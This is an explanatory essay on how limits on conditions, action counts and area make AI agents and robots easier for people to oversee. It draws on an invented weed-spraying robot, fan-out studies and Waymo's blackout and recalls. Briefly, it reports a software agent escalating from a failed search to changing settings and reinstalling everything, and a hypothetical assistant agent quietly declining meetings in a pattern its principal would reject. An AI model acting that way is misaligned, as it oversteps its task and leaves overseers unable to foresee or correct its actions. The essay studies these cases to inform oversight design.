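# Limiting where, how much and under what conditions AI agents act, so that people can oversee them

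## What is limited, and what oversight requires

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps and chooses at least some of those steps itself. Driverless cars, farm robots, laboratory robots and some weapons are agents that act in the physical world, where mistakes can injure people or destroy property and many actions are irreversible. People who build, run or regulate such agents often limit in advance where, how much and under what conditions the agents may act. These limits cap the damage a mistake can cause. They can also make an agent easier to oversee, because the people responsible for it have less to foresee and check.

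Suppose a company runs robots that drive along rows of crops, find weeds with a camera and spray each weed with herbicide. The robots may work only in sugar beet and onions, and only while the wind is below 15 kilometres an hour. After 500 sprays, each robot must wait until a person has looked at photographs of what it sprayed. Each robot must stay inside one field.

The company and its figures are invented, but European law already contains parts of the arrangement. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires the instructions for autonomous mobile machines to specify their intended travel, working areas and danger zones. It excludes farm tractors but covers machinery mounted on them. According to *The new machinery regulation is published*, a summary by CEMA, the trade association of European farm-machinery makers, the robot must also send information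 and alerts to a human supervisor, who can stop and restart it.

### Three kinds of limit

A limit is a restriction, set before or during deployment, on the conditions under which an agent may act, how many actions it may take, or where it may act. The rule about crops and wind is a limit on conditions. Engineers of driverless cars call the full list of such conditions the operational design domain. The rule about 500 sprays is a limit on number, also called an action budget, and the field boundary is a limit on area.

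Limits on where, how much and under what conditions a machine acts are much older than present-day AI. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives examples from ordinary automation. Crews may use aircraft autopilots only at specified altitudes and speeds and in specified weather. Medical infusion pumps are limited to certain dose ranges and flow rates, and industrial robots often work inside safety cages.

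The wind rule and the field boundary forbid particular actions, such as spraying in a gale or on the neighbour's land. The budget instead limits how many sprays the robot can make before a person looks. This matters because errors can accumulate through actions that each seem reasonable. United Nations University's *Why Agentic AI Needs Boundaries Before Freedom* illustrates this with a software agent that fails to find an old email. The agent rewrites its search script, installs a missing component, causes a conflict, changes other settings to fix the conflict, and finally decides that only a complete reinstallation will help. Rules about single steps might allow nearly all of this, but requiring a person to look after the third step would have ended the sequence early.

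### Action space and autonomy

Limits restrict what an agent may do, which is separate from how freely it chooses among permitted actions. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, makes this distinction for software agents. It defines the *action space* as the range of actions an agent can take, which depends on its tools and its permissions to use them. *Autonomy* is the degree to which the agent can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved.

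The two vary independently. IMDA shows this with four versions of a programming agent, and the weed robot has a counterpart to each.

| | IMDA's programming agent | Weed robot |
|---|---|---|
| Small action space, little autonomy | Lists folders, but needs approval to open a file | Can only spray one herbicide at a fixed dose, and a person confirms every spray |
| Small action space, much autonomy | Searches and reads any file, but cannot change one or reach outside systems | Can only spray one herbicide at a fixed dose, but picks the plants itself |
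| Large action space, little autonomy | Browses the web and changes files, with approval at each step or under a fixed procedure | Can spray, hoe, mix chemicals and move between fields, with approval at each step |
| Large action space, much autonomy | Browses, writes code, tests it and releases it without asking | Does all of these things as it judges best |

Limits on area and conditions shrink a robot's action space without reducing its autonomy. A robot confined to one field still picks its own targets there. The 500-spray budget reduces autonomy a little because a person steps in after each batch, but the robot still acts without human input during the batch. A company can therefore truthfully say it has limited its robots even if they have as much autonomy as before.

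IMDA also counts the scope of an agent's actions, and whether people can reverse them, among the factors that make a failure more severe, and autonomy among those that make it more likely. On that reasoning, a robot with a small action space and much autonomy may make fairly frequent but small errors. If a robot has a large action space and needs approval at every step, it relies on the person approving to catch its errors. IMDA warns that people who must approve continuously tend to over-trust the machine and stop paying attention to its alerts.

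### Four tasks of oversight

Human oversight is people's ability to foresee what an agent may do, watch it, interrupt or correct it in time, and review its work afterwards. Most accounts of oversight include a similar list. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) takes its list from the human-factors researcher Thomas Sheridan, who describes a supervisor who plans a task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes and learns for next time. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 software developers described overseeing coding agents by setting up restrictions in advance, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing finished work.

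**Judging beforehand.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that testing before deployment cannot cover everything, because developers build agents to be flexible and nobody can list all their possible action sequences and failures. For example, if the weed robot either sprays or spares each of only 500 plants, there are 2^500 possible sequences, a number with 151 digits.

But the company does not need the list to bound the harm. If each spray is one millilitre, the robot can put at most half a litre of herbicide on the wrong plants before a person looks. The boundary determines whose plants those are, and the wind rule reduces how much herbicide drifts across it. The limit on conditions also reduces the testing, since the company can try the robot in beet and onions in light wind and does not need to test it in maize. All three kinds of limit therefore make this task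 easier, provided they still hold when the robot errs. They bound only the total harm, so the company still won't know which plants the robot will get wrong.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets three preconditions for successful monitoring: the right information must reach the overseers, and they must notice the relevant signs in it and interpret them correctly. A limit on area mostly helps the information reach them, because one person at the gate or one camera on a mast can take in a field but not a county. A limit on conditions helps with interpretation. If the agent works only in sugar beet, for example, a supervisor who knows the crop can tell a misplaced spray from a correct one. A limit on how much the agent does helps little with monitoring, because each spray is as hard to judge in the moment as it would be without the limit.

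People are also bad at watching for long periods. Baum and colleagues note that attention drifts and anomalies start to look familiar. They also note that the more a process is automated, the less anyone can monitor it without giving up the benefit of automating it. For both reasons, they expect the useful work of oversight to shift to before and after the agent acts.

The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents work. The researchers suggest this was because the developers assigned work in small pieces that an agent finished quickly and a person could test separately. If so, limiting the size of tasks made up for the lack of watching, but the evidence is thin. The researchers offer the explanation as a hypothesis, 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company, and the study did not measure how many errors went undetected.

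**Stopping in time.** A person can stop a harmful action only if they can understand the situation and react in less time than the action takes to do harm. Manheim and Homewood list a mismatch between these two times among the general ways in which supervision fails. A drop of herbicide reaches a leaf in a fraction of a second, so a supervisor cannot stop or undo a bad spray, but can stop the next one. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks a person only after an irreversible act. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that irreversible actions call for intervention in real time, such as a request for confirmation before the agent acts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns, however, that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work on agents that act faster than people or whose actions are permanent.

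The budget is useful because it stops the robot on schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed a fault. The boundary helps when the danger lies beyond it. If there is a road past the hedge, the boundary makes the robot halt before it reaches the traffic, even if the supervisor is slow to react. Neither limit protects the beet plant in front of the nozzle. To protect it, the company would have to require confirmation before each spray, which would reduce the robot's autonomy. Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening requires authority, skill and an available means of intervention, so a supervisor who sees the fault but has no way to halt the robot cannot intervene under any limit.

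**Reviewing afterwards.** A limit on the number of sprays most directly reduces the work of review, because it caps how many photographs the reviewer must check. At four seconds a photograph, 500 sprays take about 33 minutes. A limit on conditions makes the photographs more alike and so easier to compare. A limit on area lets the reviewer walk the ground later to see what died. Photographs taken at the moment of spraying show only what the robot hit, because herbicide takes days to show its effect.

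But reviewing actions in small batches can hide patterns that show up only when someone looks at the batches together. Baum and colleagues describe an imaginary secretary agent that declines meetings for the head of a research group. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, a pattern the head would never have approved. Similarly, a reviewer who clears the robot's sprays 500 at a time could miss that it is slowly thinning the crop along one side of the field.

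### Control and oversight

Writers on AI disagree about what "oversight" covers. Manheim and Homewood use *control* only for operational measures that aim to prevent failure, before or during operation. They use *oversight* for measures that are either a matter of policy and governance or take place after the event. Oversight often finds failures, repairs them or gives a firm a reason to avoid the next one. They call the two together "supervision". They add that any oversight meant to prevent harm still needs control, since an alarm prevents nothing unless the person it alerts can intervene.

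By these definitions, a mechanism that shuts the nozzle when the wind rises and the enforced halt at 500 sprays are both control, while a yearly review that leads the company to lower its wind threshold is oversight. The distinction is not sharp. Manheim and Homewood use "active oversight" for people monitoring a system as it runs and stepping in, although their definition of control includes acting in real time. They also observe that a firm can describe a factory line with a human quality inspector either as an automated process that somebody oversees or as a larger system with a control inside it.

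*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) uses "oversight" to cover when an agent may proceed, pause, ask or stop, and "governance" to cover who authorised the act and who answers for it. Oversight in this sense includes much of what Manheim and Homewood call control. Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, whether they act on a single output or on trends over weeks.

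Here "human oversight" has a broad sense close to theirs, and also includes the judging done beforehand. It covers all four tasks, and a "limit" is a restriction that may make them easier. Most limits are controls in Manheim and Homewood's vocabulary. The drawback of the broad sense is that it uses one term for both preventing a harm and discovering it later. The difference is large for a robot that sprays poison, so it matters which of the two a given limit helps people do.

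### When a limit helps

The central claim is that a limit helps human oversight only if it keeps what the agent can do within what its supervisors can handle. If the company had set the budget at 50,000 sprays, the photographs would take more than 55 hours to check, and in practice somebody would look at only a sample.

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a rough measure when no better one exists. Suppose reviewers notice 90% of the errors they look at and can correct half of those. If they review all 500 sprays, they correct 1 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, of the robot's errors. If they have time to review only 500 out of 50,000, coverage drops to 0.01 and they correct only 0.45% of the errors. The tighter budget improves only coverage. If reviewers cannot tell a young beet from a weed, or cannot save a plant once it has been sprayed, the product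 stays near zero however small the batch.

Dayos, a software company featured in IMDA's framework, decided what its agent may do by scoring every type of internal IT request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, with audits every two weeks. It needs an engineer's approval to act on another 30%, and it does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. The account comes from the company itself and gives no error rates, so it shows that a firm can set limits based on what people can review, but not that doing so caught more mistakes.

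Two kinds of evidence would count against the claim. The first is limits that reduce harm with no supervisor at all, and these exist. A fuel-injection pump runs too fast for anyone to oversee, so engineers keep it safe by defining its limits completely in advance. Manheim and Homewood accept this for narrow systems whose possible situations engineers can fully describe. The claim therefore has to be about oversight rather than safety in general, since a fence may keep a robot off the road whether or not anybody is watching. The second is close limits that leave people no better at catching errors. Autopilots, infusion pumps and caged robots combine strict limits with continuous human monitoring, but Manheim and Homewood note that inattention to alarms, miscommunication and human error still lead to failures in these systems. How much a supervisor can handle is therefore a separate question,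 and it becomes harder when one person monitors many machines.

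## How many machines a person can supervise

A farm gains little from a weed robot that needs a full-time supervisor, so the company will want one person to look after several. Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of robots one person can handle at once the *fan-out*. It depends on how long each robot can work without attention and how long each intervention takes, and limits on the robots change both of these durations.

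### The fan-out formula

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, by Olsen and Goodrich, defines a robot's *neglect time* as how long it can go unattended before its effectiveness falls below a chosen minimum acceptable level. An unattended robot tends to become less effective as it meets an obstacle, drifts off course or reaches the end of its instructions. In their example, a robot drives in whatever direction the user sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits.

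The *interaction time* is how long the person spends on the robot at each intervention. (Olsen and Goodrich prefer to speak of "interaction effort", because most of the work is mental and hard to time.) Each robot goes through a cycle of one intervention and one period of neglect, so it takes up this share of the person's time:

interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

A robot that takes up a tenth of someone's time leaves room for nine more. Fan-out is therefore the same fraction turned upside down:

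fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

If a weed robot works alone for 20 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, it takes up 2 of every 22 minutes of a person's time, so one person can handle 11 robots. On stony ground full of unfamiliar weeds, the same robot might last only 5 minutes alone and need 3 minutes of help. It then takes up 3 of every 8 minutes, and the fan-out drops to about 2.7, so in practice one person could look after two robots.

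A later paper, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, counts only the robots doing useful work at a given moment. By that count, the "+1" disappears if a robot stands idle while someone helps it. The supervisor in the first example still serves 11 robots, but on average only 10 are working, since one is always waiting for her to finish.

The formula probably overestimates how many robots one person can supervise when the team is large. Olsen and Goodrich divide an intervention into choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and giving the instruction. With more robots, choosing takes longer, and so does understanding, because the supervisor has to recall or rediscover what each one was doing. They suspect that the effort of understanding a new situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

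### Experiments with simulated robots

Olsen and Wood tested the formula by holding races. Eight people sat at identical workstations, each with 18 simulated robots, and tried to find 10 targets in a maze as fast as possible. Each person ran eight races, and the first three finishers in each race won money. In some races the robots stopped at any obstacle, in some they bounced off obstacles and kept going, and in some they could plan a path around nearby obstacles. Olsen and Wood then repeated the competition with fewer obstacles, and again with a lower screen resolution that forced people to scroll. They measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion.

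| Robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, with scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at obstacles | 1.46 | 1.84 | 1.12 |
| Bounces off them | 2.94 | 3.36 | 2.47 |
| Plans around them | 5.11 | 9.09 | 3.97 |

All three kinds of robot had the same controls, so if the formula is right, interventions should have taken about equally long with each kind. Olsen and Wood calculated the interaction time from the other two quantities and got 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88 for the three robots in the first competition, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the calculated interaction time rose when fan-out was close to 1 and people spent nearly all their time giving commands to a single robot.

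These results support the formula as a rough guide to how busy a person can keep their robots. They are weaker evidence about oversight, because the robots never crashed and the groups were small. The researchers also counted moving robots rather than mistakes that people noticed, and someone could keep nine robots moving without looking closely at any of them.

Olsen and Wood first estimated neglect time by letting a robot run until it got stuck, but the estimates came out too long. Videotapes showed that users often saw a robot heading for a dead end and redirected it before it stopped. Users also gave robots short, easy goals when they did not trust them with longer ones. A supervisor who waits for robots to signal that they need help can handle more of them, but she gives up these early corrections.

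### How limits change the two times

The obstacle results show that limiting the conditions robots work in can let one person supervise more of them. In the easier maze, the planning robots ran about 68% longer between interventions, while each intervention took about as long as before, so fan-out rose from 5.11 to 9.09. Keeping weeding robots in beet and onion fields would have a similar effect if unfamiliar plants caused most of their requests for help. But a limit can also lead to more requests. If each robot has to call the supervisor whenever a gust exceeds 15 kilometres an hour, it will run for less time between interventions. A robot can avoid this by pausing without calling and resuming by itself when the wind drops.

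Limiting the area where robots work mainly shortens the interventions, because a supervisor who knows the one field her robots work in has less to find out each time she turns to one. But if the area is too small for the number of robots, they get in each other's way. When Olsen and Wood started all the robots in one corner of the maze, fan-out was low because few could get moving, and the researchers had to spread them around the edge.

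An action budget limits how long a machine can work unattended. A weed robot that sprays every 12 seconds reaches a budget of 500 sprays after 100 minutes. If reviewing the photographs then takes 33 minutes, one person can keep up with four robots. A smaller budget shortens the working time and the review in proportion, so fan-out stays the same unless each review also takes some fixed time. If calling up the field's history adds five minutes to each review, fan-out is 3.6 with a budget of 500 sprays and 2.7 with a budget of 100.

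Slower robots also need attention less often. Olsen and Wood ran the bouncing robots at five speeds, and fan-out fell from 4.44 at the slowest speed to 1.62 at five times that speed, because faster robots reached trouble sooner. Olsen and Goodrich warn against slowing robots just to raise the neglect time, since a robot that moves very slowly towards its target is easy to supervise but gets little done.

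### When many machines need help at once

With 11 robots, the supervisor in the first example has no spare time, and she can keep up only if the robots ask for help exactly two minutes apart. Suppose instead that both times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution often used in queueing models. A robot then waits an average of 4.3 minutes for her help, even though she is idle about a sixth of the time. With five robots, the average wait is just under a minute. A company that cares how long a stopped machine waits should therefore give each person far fewer machines than the formula allows.

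Real requests can bunch more than this, because the same problem can affect machines that work separately. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in a later study of human-robot teams, assume that the robots' tasks are independent. Eleven weeding robots in eleven fields would satisfy that assumption, but rising wind could still halt them all within a minute of each other.

The supervisor must then decide which robot to help first. Olsen and Goodrich compare her to a guard watching security cameras. Showing each camera in turn saves the guard the effort of choosing, but a quick intruder may slip past. Software that picks the camera with the most movement works until a windstorm, when it shows only waving trees. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) treats overseeing software agents as a similar problem, in which people must allocate attention as well as issue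 commands.

### The San Francisco blackout

Driverless-vehicle companies use remote assistants to help vehicles that cannot resolve a situation by themselves, usually by giving advice rather than steering. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told US senator Edward Markey that assistants at the driverless-truck company Aurora can only make suggestions, and that a truck whose request goes unanswered should make a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

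Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that Waymo, the largest company in this account, had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for its 3,000 driverless taxis as of 17 February 2026. That is about 43 vehicles per assistant. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Markey of the same date, the assistants take requests from a common pool rather than watching particular cars. The letter also says that each exchange typically lasts seconds and that the cars resolve most of their questions before anyone answers. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 assistants could serve the whole fleet as long as each car needed an answer no more than about once every 21 minutes. Outsiders cannot check how close Waymo comes to this limit, because the company treats its staffing ratios and how often cars request help as trade secrets.

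On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo had about 1,000 cars, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also asked a human assistant for confirmation. This worked at first. As the blackout lasted into the evening, requests grew until they overloaded the assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco's report on a later city hearing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and late answers added to the congestion.

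If 500 cars request help at the same moment and 70 assistants need one minute for each, the last car waits about 7 minutes for an assistant. This assumes that every assistant is free to help San Francisco and that no new requests arrive. But in a blackout, a car that receives help drives on to the next dark junction and may need help again. The staffing figures date from two months after the event, so the number on duty that night may have been different.

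Waymo also blamed the surge for slow answers on its hotline for police and firefighters, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that one spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo's roadside crews or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars, and first responders moved two more themselves, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). KQED also reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled for two minutes or longer, but that figure may count stops rather than cars, since it exceeds the size of the whole city fleet in Axios's account. Waymo told the state regulator that stalled cars obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios's *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

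The explanation for the backlog comes mainly from Waymo. The blackout also knocked out mobile networks, and Axios raised losing contact with remote staff as a separate risk. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That fits Waymo's account, because the cars stopped and asked for confirmation as designed. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment as a precaution to keep people involved. A few assistants could answer a small fleet then, but as the fleet grew, the checks could produce more requests than the assistants could handle.

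Stalled cars also trapped one another. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard if assistants handle each car separately. More assistants would shorten the queue of cars waiting for help, but someone would still have to see the whole street to decide which cars to free first.

Companies can respond by reducing the number of requests or the number of machines. Waymo chose mainly to reduce requests, sending its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the formula, this lengthens the time each car spends alone. It also removes some human checks, so it is safe only if the cars judge dark junctions well without them. Waymo's representatives told the hearing that the company had also improved its staffing for major incidents, but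 they gave no figure for extra staff.

Another company, Zoox, described the second approach in its reply to Markey. It monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will call in more staff, move requests between centres or make fewer taxis available. The last measure limits the number of machines to what people can handle, but it helps in a blackout only if it allows for bad conditions in advance. If every Waymo car had needed a one-minute answer after each five minutes of driving, the fan-out would have been 6, and 70 assistants could have covered 420 cars, less than half the city's fleet. Waymo eventually suspended service during the blackout and directed its cars to park, but many were already stuck.

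Even a prompt answer can be wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The report emphasizes transmission delays, which at Waymo average 150 milliseconds to American centres and 250 to those abroad. In the blackout, the delays that mattered lasted minutes and came from the queue. A faster connection also does little to help a person who has seconds to understand a street she was not watching, which is the problem Olsen and Goodrich identified.

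### Losing attention and skill

Fan-out calculations usually treat the time per intervention as fixed, but an intervention may take longer after a long period without one. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the less practice its operators get and the less they know about what it is doing. They are therefore least prepared to take over when the system fails and they are most needed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this argument to AI agents.

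Suppose better software lets the weed robots work alone for 60 minutes instead of 20. At 2 minutes per intervention, fan-out rises from 11 to 31. But if the supervisor is now out of practice and needs 6 minutes per intervention to work out what has gone wrong and fix it, fan-out falls back to 11. The company might not discover this until it has given her 31 robots.

A supervisor can lose either attention or skill without losing the other. A person watching one robot that needs her once an hour has little to do, so her attention will wander. Someone serving 31 robots is busy all day, but she sees only their exceptional cases and may forget what ordinary work looks like. Remote assistants who take requests from a pool are closer to the person serving 31 robots.

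The paper's evidence comes mostly from people who use chatbots and coding agents. Developers who rely on coding agents, for example, become "cognitively distant" from the code they have to review and struggle to fix even simple faults. People adapted to search engines, but the paper argues that agents are different because a search engine only returns results, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while following a plan with many steps. That makes it reasonable to expect the problem to persist, but it does not show how severe it is among people who supervise machines in fields or on roads.

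Tight limits could make supervision worse. Robots that work only in two crops and light wind produce similar photographs with few errors, and a reviewer who has seen thousands of correct sprays may stop looking properly. She also gets no practice with the difficult cases she will face if a robot ever leaves its limits. But an action budget replaces hours of watching with short, scheduled reviews, which should make it easier to stay attentive. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of limit. A company could find out by comparing how many errors reviewers catch under tight and loose limits, but not from Olsen and Wood's races, which were short and competitive.

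*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes that employers plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate people between tasks, enforce breaks, and have experts regularly do the underlying work without AI. Employers could also check whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same. These proposals draw on earlier research, and the paper has not tested them together. It warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that reviewers may try to score well on the measure instead of reviewing carefully.

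Planted errors measure detection directly. The weed company could add five photographs of wrongly sprayed beet to each batch of 500, but it would have to judge reviewers over many batches. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors will still miss at least one of the five in about 41% of batches, so a single miss is weak evidence that she needs a break.

Incentives seem to affect how many machines a person can supervise. In their early sessions, Olsen and Wood paid people simply to take part, and some made little effort. When they offered prizes for winning, fan-out was much higher and more uniform. But the prizes rewarded speed, and a supervisor paid for speed has a reason to approve doubtful cases without checking them properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* therefore recommends removing targets for the volume of work and rewarding careful review.

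Driverless-vehicle companies already use some of these remedies. Waymo's letter describes retraining every six months, monthly coaching based on samples of each assistant's work, and software that lets a tired assistant log out and passes new requests to others. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed that Waymo's practices followed an industry standard, but that doesn't show how many mistakes assistants make. Tesla's reply says its remote operators do about 7.5 hours of active work per shift, while Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks. Aurora measures its assistants' performance but included no error rates in its answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether the longer shifts make assistants less attentive.

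## Limits on the conditions of operation

How much a supervisor needs to know depends partly on how many kinds of situation her machines can get into. Makers of driverless cars restrict these situations with an operational design domain, the list of conditions in which they intend a car to drive itself. A domain might include dry city streets by day and leave out snow, unpaved roads and freeways. Writing such a list is fairly easy, but building a machine that detects when the conditions no longer hold is much harder.

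### From a list to a working limit

Much of the vocabulary comes from J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard by the American engineering association SAE International. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). The levels depend on who drives and who handles the *fallback*, the safe behaviour needed when the system cannot carry on, for instance because it has left its domain. At Level 3, a person in the car must be ready to take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system must be able to reach a safe state, such as a stop at the roadside, without anyone's help. A Level 5 system could drive anywhere, so it would not need a fallback for leaving its domain.

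The J3016 levels of driving automation describe the role designers intend a person to have. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver under the standard. A regulator can therefore use a car's level to determine who should be supervising it, but not whether anyone is doing so.

The April 2021 edition of J3016 is still current. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a joint version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), and has marked it for revision. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), J3016's maintainers keep it general, at a "Constitution" level, and let other groups write the detailed definitions.

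ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), is a detailed standard, still in its first edition, that gives developers a common format for describing a design domain. It arranges the conditions in a hierarchy that covers fixed conditions, such as zones and road layout, and changing ones, such as weather and traffic. It also separates the design domain from the *target operational domain*, the set of conditions a car can expect to meet where it will work. If a city has fog and the design domain excludes it, the developer knows the car will sometimes have to fall back.

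For the list to work as a limit, the developer must also test the car in the listed conditions, and the car must check continually on the road whether those conditions still hold. When one of them stops holding, the car must fall back by pulling over, waiting or asking a person for help, and it must begin early enough to do so safely. If fog can close in within a minute and the car needs 30 seconds to find a safe place to stop, it must start looking at least 30 seconds before the fog closes in.

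ISO 34503 mainly covers how to list the conditions in which an automated car is designed to operate. ISO states that the standard does not cover basic test procedures for those conditions or requirements for monitoring them. A company can therefore specify, in the correct format, a domain that excludes fog and still sell a car that drives into fog without detecting it. Tests in clear weather give little assurance about how the car will then behave.

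### A domain for the weed robot

The fictional weed-spraying company could write its domain in four lines. For each line, the table shows what the robot's equipment can and cannot verify.

| Condition | Limit | What the robot can verify | What it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | Sugar beet or onions | That it is in a field the farm has recorded as beet or onions | That the record is right and the plants look like those in the tests |
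| Wind | Below 15 km/h | The wind speed at its own sensor | The strength of the next gust, or the wind at the far end of the field |
| Light | From one hour after sunrise to one hour before sunset | The time | That glare, long shadows or a dirty lens are not spoiling its pictures |
| People | Nobody within 10 metres | That someone is standing in the open nearby | That nobody is kneeling behind a trailer |

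Wind is the simplest condition because the robot only has to compare a measurement with a threshold. If the sensor can be wrong by 2 km/h, the robot should stop spraying at a reading of 13. It should then wait for the wind to drop well below that, say to 10, before it resumes. Otherwise a wind hovering around 13 would make it stop and start repeatedly.

The robot can obey the rule about light and still take bad pictures, because the company wants clear images and uses the time of day as a convenient stand-in for them. The company could check clarity more directly by having the robot photograph a printed pattern on its own frame every few minutes and stop if the pattern is blurred.

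The hardest condition to confirm is that no people are in the field, because someone may be there undetected. The company would have to make sure the field is empty by other means, such as locking the gate and having a worker walk the field before the robot starts. This adds a task to human oversight, and the limit then depends on the worker doing it reliably.

The right fallback also depends on which condition has failed. In a strong wind, the robot can stop spraying and wait. If a person appears, it should stop moving as well. If the plants do not match the farm's record, it should call the supervisor, because waiting will not correct the record.

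### What a narrower domain saves

Suppose the company sold a robot for five crops, three strengths of wind, three kinds of light (day, dusk and night) and fields with or without people. That makes 5 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 90 combinations. The domain in the table allows only two of these, beet or onions in light wind, by day, with nobody near. If each combination takes 50 test runs, the company needs 100 runs instead of 4,500. It can also show a new supervisor both combinations in a morning, which it couldn't do with 90.

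The actual reduction in testing is smaller, because many of the 90 combinations would resemble one another and a sensible company would not test each one separately. The company also has to test how the robot behaves at the edges of the domain, including whether it detects that it is standing in maize.

A clear domain also gives supervisors an easy check. A supervisor must know what a young beet plant looks like to judge whether a spray was correct, but she needs only a clock to see that a robot is spraying at midnight, and she can stop it without knowing what has gone wrong. This helps most when the supervisor is new or has many robots to watch.

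### Conditions with vague edges

Some important conditions have no natural boundary. Waymo once recalled its driverless taxis after one drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. (Recalling a car's software usually means updating it.) A wet road floods gradually, and a camera image of the water's surface may give little idea of its depth.

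A developer could replace "flooded" with a number, such as five centimetres of standing water. That limit is exact, but it is useless unless the car can measure depth. The developer could instead write a cruder rule that the car can follow, such as keeping out of any street where water covers a whole lane. That rule would stop many cars after ordinary rain, and every needless stop may produce a call to a remote assistant. People who write a domain often have to choose between a condition that describes the danger accurately and one that the machine can check.

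### Conditions the machine fails to recognise

In November 2026 Waymo issued two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo's filing included 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. Waymo said none caused a collision or an injury. California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways.

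Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States while it worked on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In effect, the company removed freeways from the domain because its cars could not reliably recognise closed lanes. A car can identify a freeway from its map, but to identify a closed lane it has to interpret cones, signs and parked trucks that a road crew may have put out an hour ago. The broader limit is easier to keep, but it also rules out open freeway lanes.

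Engadget reports that Waymo had recalled cars earlier in the year for a similar problem, entering freeway construction zones at speed, and had resumed freeway service in the summer. The autumn incidents followed within months. Either the earlier fix was incomplete or the closed lanes differed from the situations it covered. Both suggest that Waymo had misjudged what its cars could recognise.

The other recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, according to AutoSpies's account of the filing, a Waymo car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with another vehicle. The car had recognised the officer's signal, but it acted as if the instruction had ended when the officer disappeared from view. Waymo finished sending out an update for this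 fault in early November.

The weed robot could make the same error if someone steps out of sight behind its tank. A safer rule is to treat a danger as present until there is positive evidence that it has gone. For example, the robot could stay still until it sees the person walk away or the supervisor confirms that the area is clear. The drawback is that the robot would wait longer and call the supervisor more often.

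Machines that learn from examples may also fail to detect that they have left their domain. Suppose the company trains the robot's software to sort every plant into beet, onion or weed. If the robot enters a lettuce field, the software still has to choose one of the three, and it may choose "weed" with high confidence. So although a low confidence score is a useful warning, a high one does not prove that the robot is inside its domain. A runtime monitor, a separate component that can block the robot's actions, would help only if it had another way to check where the robot is, such as a map of the fields.

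### Emergencies inside the domain

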